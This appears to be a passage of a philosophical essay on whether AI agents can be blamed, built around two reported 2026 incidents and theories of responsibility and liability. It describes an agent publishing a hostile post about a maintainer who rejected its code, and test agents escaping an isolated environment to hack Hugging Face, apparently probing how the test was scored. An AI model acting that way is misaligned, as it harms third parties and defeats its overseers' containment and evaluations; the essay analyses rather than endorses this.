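Paying victims from a fund seems sensible, but suing the agent itself is harder to make sense of. Schmitz and Bryson argue that anything that takes part in a system of justice must respond to its penalties, as people do because they mind losing money or years of their lives. A fine works on a corporation because its directors and shareholders want to keep the money. A court might be able to seize an ownerless agent's funds to compensate the victim, but this would penalize the agent only if losing the funds changed what it did.

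The framework is also easy to misapply. Harvard Magazine's example of a wolf is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents had a known owner, so by the framework's definitions they were closer to escaped pit bulls.

Weinstock expects real wolves to appear in two ways. Agents may create other agents through thousands of layers, until nobody can connect the harm to the person who started it. People may also set an agent running and forget about it, leaving an agent he compares to a stray dog. The stray is the better comparison in both cases, since every AI agent, unlike a wolf, exists because somebody built or launched something, even if nobody can now find out who. Tagging agents at launch would make that person much easier to find.

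## What it would mean to blame a machine

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. A tag identifying the agent's owner would have been useful then. It would have mattered less in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI came forward within days. People had good reason to be angry about both incidents, but it is much less clear whether they could sensibly be angry with the agents.

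### Two incidents of 2026

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free code library for drawing charts. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), an account that appeared to be run by an AI agent offered a small speed improvement to the library, and Shambaugh turned it down. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written denouncing him.

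Shambaugh sets out the evidence in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's post attacking Shambaugh was about 1,100 words long and contained obvious factual errors. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. Its operator came forward anonymously after six days. They said they had set up the agent as a social experiment and told it to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. They denied telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading the post beforehand. When the agent reported that people were criticising it, the operator told it to "act more professional". The account went quiet after Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, perhaps as a result.

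Nobody can check most of this. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. If the operator directed it, this was an ordinary case of one person attacking another with a new tool.

In the July incident, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and put them in what was meant to be an isolated environment. KQED reported that the models had instructions to hack, but not to leave that environment or break into another company. They did both. OpenAI said at first that the models were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

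Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to a timeline in Fortune (2026), OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents had done it and publicly claimed responsibility the next day. Since then a public interest law group and the state of California have sued the company, but nobody has sued the agents.

### Resentment and the objective attitude

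The best-known account of blame comes from P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. If someone treads on your hand, it hurts just as much by accident as out of contempt, but you will resent it only if it was done out of contempt. Strawson thought resentment responds to the good or ill will that people show us. He grouped it with gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings as *reactive attitudes*. The equivalents of resentment are indignation, felt on someone else's behalf, and guilt, felt towards oneself.

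People give up resentment for two sorts of reason. They may learn that the person who trod on their hand didn't see it, or that someone pushed her. She showed no ill will, but she is still someone they could resent on another occasion. Or they may learn that the person is a small child or is severely deluded. They then stop treating him, at least for now, as someone who owes them goodwill, and take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude*, seeing him as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. They can fear, pity and even in some ways love him, but they can't resent or quarrel with him.

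Strawson noticed that parents move between treating a child as a participant in moral life and managing her. They can't treat a toddler as a full participant, but she would never become one if they only managed her. So they tell her off as if she understood a little more than she does.

The objective attitude is the right one to take to the delivery robot. A man with a bruised ankle may swear at it, but he would feel silly if he were still angry with it the next day. Shambaugh's response to Rathbun was mostly objective too. He studied how the operator had configured it, estimated how far it had acted alone and asked for someone to turn it off, which are all sensible ways to deal with a hazard.

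But unlike a hazard, Rathbun wrote a post that looked exactly like an expression of ill will. Whether it was one depends on what ill will means. If it means giving someone's interests too little weight, a functionalist can say that the agent showed it, since it treated a stranger's reputation as something it could damage to get its code accepted. If ill will requires hostile feelings, nobody has evidence that the agent had any. Strawson didn't have machines in mind and doesn't settle which meaning applies.

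### Which thing to blame

Blame also needs a target that still exists. A man who told a lie last week is the same man today, but it is hard to say what counts as the same AI agent over time.

Rathbun's operator switched between several models from several companies, so there may have been no single model behind everything the agent did. The agent's continuity came from a few files. According to one of them, which described its personality, it would start each session afresh and these files were its memory. If the operator had copied the files to a second computer, there would have been two Rathbuns with an equal claim to having written the post. Meanwhile, the underlying models were presumably doing harmless work for thousands of other people.

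So the best candidate for blame is a model together with its instructions and notes, not the model alone. The Hugging Face case supports this. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. If the other 500 ran on the same models, blaming "the model" would blame them too. Engineers may still have good reason to retrain the model to prevent another attack, but that reason would apply even if nobody was at fault.

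### What blame is for

Philosophers have proposed several purposes for blame, including protest, correction, desert and repair. These don't all work equally well on software.

Pamela Hieronymi argues that an unchallenged wrong stands as a claim that the victim may be treated that way, and that resentment is a protest against this claim. Shambaugh's articles protested well by telling thousands of readers that the accusations were false and that nobody should treat volunteers like that. But because the articles were for those readers, they would have worked just as well if Rathbun had never read them.

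Gary Watson holds that blame is also a demand for better treatment, addressed to the wrongdoer, so it only makes sense if the wrongdoer can understand the demand. An agent that runs on a language model can at least answer a complaint. To test whether it was responding to the substance of the complaint, a researcher could send it two equally angry complaints, one justified and one baseless. If it apologised for both, it would be responding to the anger. Even if it responded well, the complaint would reach only that copy of the agent, unless it recorded the complaint where other copies could read it.

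Parents, teachers and managers blame people partly to improve their behaviour. Software is far easier to correct than people are, and engineers can correct every copy at once without blaming it. Rathbun's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction never to back down when it was right. Deleting those lines would probably have improved its conduct more than any reproach. Telling an agent off is worthwhile only if it changes the agent's later behaviour, as it might if the agent kept notes. The operator's remark about acting professionally may have been a weak correction of this kind.

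Retributivists think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or lose something, whether or not this does any good. Deleting a program isn't obviously a loss to the program, and if there is a backup, anybody can restore it in a few minutes. Retraining raises a different problem, because the retrained system may have none of the traits that made punishment seem deserved.

If AI systems could suffer, they could be punished, but copying would make punishment absurd. If 700 copies of an agent carried out one break-in, a court would have to decide whether each deserved the full sentence. A company could also make a new copy of the offender and hand that over to be punished instead.

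Wrongdoers can also apologise, compensate their victims and earn back trust. An agent can do some of this without feeling anything. Rathbun could have taken the post down, published a correction of the false claims and told the sites that had repeated them. An apology means little if the attack stays online, whoever makes it. Agents usually own nothing, so a person or a company has to pay the compensation. People could come to trust an agent again by watching how it behaves, much as they do with each other, but only if its operator doesn't replace the model behind it in the meantime.

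Blaming software can achieve correction and the practical side of repair, but people can get both by treating the agent as a faulty product. Desert applies least well to software. Protest is the most interesting of the four for a theory of moral agency, because whether it makes sense to protest *to* an agent depends on how well the agent responds to moral reasons.

### The responsibility gap

If blaming the machine achieves so little, the obvious alternative is to blame the people behind it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that for some machines this would be unfair. His argument runs roughly like this:

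1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. Some machines go on learning after they leave the factory, so their makers and users can't in principle predict or control everything they do.
3. So nobody is responsible for some of what these machines do.

Matthias traced how programmers had gradually lost control. A programmer can find the line of ordinary code that caused a mistake, but a neural network has no such line. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes, so some of its errors are part of normal operation, not signs of bad workmanship. He thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a *responsibility gap*, harm for which it seems fair to blame no one.

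Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commander or the aircraft itself. The programmers warned the army that the aircraft might choose badly, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander sent the aircraft out but didn't choose the target, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less his orders explain what it did. Sparrow doesn't think the aircraft can be responsible either, because he thinks moral responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, punishment has to cause suffering, and machines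 can't suffer. He concludes that sending such a weapon to war is unethical, because justice in war requires that someone be answerable for each death.

He also considers machines that could suffer. We would owe them the kind of concern we owe soldiers, so there would be little point in sending them to die in a soldier's place.

Sparrow's link between responsibility and punishment is doubtful, because a murderer who dies before his trial cannot be punished but is still to blame. Sparrow could answer that the murderer, unlike an autonomous weapon, was the kind of being that can suffer. That answer is fair, but his argument then depends on the disputed claim that moral agents must be sentient.

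John Danaher added the *retribution gap* in 2016. His claim is partly that when something goes badly wrong, people want a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. As robots cause more of the harm, people will look for culprits among the robots and those connected with them, but the robots won't be fitting targets and often nobody else will be either. Danaher worried that people would pick scapegoats. He also saw an opportunity for critics of retribution, since robots might help people give it up.

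In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the car's backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, since she was supposed to be watching the road, but she was also the person with the least influence over how the car worked. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

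### How much of the gap is left

Matthias's second step is true in one sense and often false in another. OpenAI couldn't have predicted which company its agents would attack, or when. But someone can be to blame for a harm without predicting its details. A man who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is to blame if a child is shot, even though he didn't know which child would pick it up.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's own technical account, that the company missed or didn't act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), he called the attack "entirely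 foreseeable", given that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). Suing only one laboratory may be unfair, but if the laboratories had identified the problem before July, his reply makes the attack look more foreseeable.

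Shambaugh's case is less clear. He thinks the operator may have written a combative personality file and then neglected the agent, in which case the attack was a predictable result of carelessness. The agent may also have edited the file itself, since the standard version of the file invites agents to do so. The operator said they didn't know when the line about never backing down appeared. But someone who lets an agent rewrite its own character, publish anything and run for days with hardly any supervision has taken a risk with other people's reputations, even if they couldn't have guessed who would be harmed.

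Other replies don't depend on foresight. Sven Nyholm argues that self-driving cars and military robots collaborate with people who supervise them and can stop or update them. If so, the commander of Sparrow's aircraft is like an officer whose subordinate commits a crime, and officers are held responsible for what they allow. Manufacturers can also accept responsibility in advance, as Volvo did in 2015 when it said it would be liable for its cars whenever they drove themselves.

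Volvo's promise fills a gap in compensation but leaves a gap in blame. If a careful company's car causes an accident that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, the company will pay, but the victim has no reason to resent it. I don't think this remaining gap is very troubling. People already live with accidents that are nobody's fault, such as a healthy branch breaking in a freak gust, and wanting someone to blame doesn't mean that anyone is at fault. The gap is troubling when a company deliberately gives up the control that would have made it responsible, but then people can blame the company for giving up that control.

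### Choosing practices instead of testing for agency

If Hakli and Mäkelä are right that engineering a robot prevents it from being responsible, people should instead blame whoever engineered it, since they can answer for what the robot did. But Hakli and Mäkelä's view excludes every engineered machine from responsibility, however well it responds to reasons, which Frankfurt would dispute.

Behdadi and Munthe propose not waiting for philosophers to settle that dispute. Instead of asking whether machines meet the conditions for moral agency, they ask how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume it. They call this a normative approach because it concerns what people ought to do. The practices can be separated, so it may make sense to include a machine in one but not another. The table applies their question to an agent like Rathbun.

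| Practice | Is there a use for including the agent? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asking why it did something | Yes, if people check the answer against its records | People take a made-up explanation for the real one |
| Telling it that it did wrong | Only if the criticism affects what it does later | The victim wastes time on something that forgets |
| Expecting it to put things right | Yes, where it can, for instance by removing a post | A machine's apology replaces a person's |
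| Resenting it | Hardly any | The operator escapes attention |
| Fining or punishing it | None, unless losing something changes its behaviour | The victim gets nothing and the owner pays nothing |

The normative approach is practical. A company that has to decide this week what its agent should do after hurting a customer can use it without a theory of consciousness. But it can't completely replace the older question of who deserves blame. Suppose people felt much better after a public ceremony in which an agent was shamed and deleted, and the ceremony did no other harm. Whether this was fair would still depend on whether the agent had done anything to deserve it and whether the agent could suffer. We wouldn't accept such a ceremony for a toddler, however satisfying it was, because toddlers don't deserve it. So the normative approach needs some account of who can deserve blame, at least when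 blame might hurt its target.

### Whether blaming machines shields people

In July OpenAI said that two of its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and it also accepted responsibility itself. These statements are consistent if the models were responsible only in the sense of having caused the attack. But Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the Associated Press that describing the attack as an AI acting on its own deflects some criticism from the company, since people decided to switch off the safeguards (*OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In the same article, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, says that the agents carried out the hack by themselves, as far as anyone can tell, and with more autonomy than he had seen before.

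Cools and Shea-Blymyer can both be right. People chose to run dangerous agents with reduced safeguards, and the agents then did something nobody had told them to do. Cools goes too far when he says that the system "followed specific instructions", because it was told to hack but not to leave the test environment. Verschure's verdict that such failures are human is consistent with the agents having gone beyond their instructions.

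The worry is greater when someone proposes that responsibility could move. According to Neuroscience News, Martela's research raises the possibility that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent. That wording makes it sound as if the developer must give up responsibility before the agent can have it.

One agent's guilt usually doesn't reduce another's. If a man pays someone to burn down his neighbour's shop, both are fully to blame. If a teenager steals a car, both he and the adult who taught him how may be to blame. So even if an AI agent were a full moral agent, its developer would be no less responsible for training it carelessly or releasing it. Floridi's separation of accountability from responsibility allows for something similar, since the program can be the source of the harm while people answer for its design.

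This reply is correct about blame, but when damages are divided, assigning a share to one party can reduce what the others owe. Suppose a court values a victim's losses at $100,000 and divides the fault between a company and a careless user, 70 to 30, and the user then disappears. If the law makes each of them liable for the whole sum, the victim can collect all of it from the company. If each owes only their own share, the victim gets $70,000. Now suppose that, under the second rule, the court gave 60 per cent of the fault to an AI agent with no assets and split the rest between the company and the user in the same proportions. The company would owe $28,000 and the user $12,000, so blaming the machine would shield them both and leave the victim at least $60,000 short.

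### How people share out blame

Experiments partly support both the worry and the reply. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes an earlier study in which participants read about real cases, such as software that gave photos racist labels, and said how much they blamed the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. In some versions, the researcher made the AI seem more human by giving it a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Participants blamed the AI more when they saw it as having a more human-like mind. When they had to divide the blame, the extra blame on the AI left less for the company. But when they rated each party separately, the company's rating did not fall, so people seem able to blame a machine more without blaming the company less.

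People don't blame machines and humans equally, and which one they blame more varies. *Road rage against the machine* reports that people tend to blame intelligent machines more than humans for the same harm, and that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed a similar bias against driverless cars. Both models learned from human writing, so they may have picked up the bias there. But in a 2020 study of cars that share control with a driver, Edmond Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the driver more than the car when both had made mistakes.

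In two experiments published in *Frontiers in Psychology* in 2026, with 195 and 374 participants, people blamed a language model less than a manager for biased hiring decisions. People probably judge discrimination and crashes by different standards. They see a crash as poor performance, and they expect machines to perform well, whereas they see discrimination as an expression of contempt, which they doubt a machine can feel. Earlier research by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues supports this. As Strawson would lead us to expect, participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, because they were less inclined to see the algorithm as prejudiced.

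The 2026 experiments also gave participants essays for or against free will. If people blame a manager and a model differently because of their beliefs about free will, changing those beliefs should change the blame. But essays are a weak way to test this, because a 2022 meta-analysis by Oliver Genschow and colleagues found that such texts shift belief in free will only slightly, and found little evidence that they affect anything else.

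Moral conclusions do not follow directly from these results. An applicant loses the same job whether a biased model or a biased manager rejects them. If people are less outraged by the model, companies have an incentive to let it reject applicants.

### How the law assigns conduct

Courts have mostly avoided asking whether a machine is to blame by treating its actions as those of whoever uses it. In a 2024 Canadian tribunal case, Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a man he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay. US law has treated contracts similarly for years. Under a uniform act that nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract for their owners even if no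 human knew about it.

Assigning conduct is easier than assigning a state of mind. The main US statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and lawyers writing on Mondaq point out that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. A prosecutor would seem to need either a person who did intend it or a way to treat the agents' goal as the company's intention. Courts convict corporations based on their employees' intentions, but an AI agent isn't an employee, and the standard and functionalist camps disagree about whether it can have intentions.

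The people suing OpenAI have tried to get round the difficulty of blaming a machine. In September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest group, sued the company in California. The group alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the Hugging Face break-in knowingly or through "willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also alleges that the agents themselves acted knowingly, so the complaint uses the language of mental states for both people and machines. The group wants a court order to prevent further attacks, not damages. OpenAI called the suit without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's own suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, and asks for $2,500 per violation. Because that suit is based on how OpenAI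 tested its models, the state doesn't need to show that anybody meant to attack Hugging Face.

California also has a law, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, which leaves room for Matthias's argument. The data-protection lawyer Ilia Kolochenko thinks that blaming the machine is no excuse in law anyway. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, he expects the company that runs an agent to be liable even if another company made the model, and says that suing the maker afterwards rarely works because of the disclaimers in the contract.

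Several U.S. states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient. These laws don't settle whether a machine could be a moral agent, just as treating corporations as legal persons doesn't show that they feel anything. Nor can a legislature make a system nonsentient by declaring it so. But legal persons can own property, be sued and carry a share of the fault, so denying AI systems that status makes it harder for a company to leave most of the blame and damages with an agent that can't pay.
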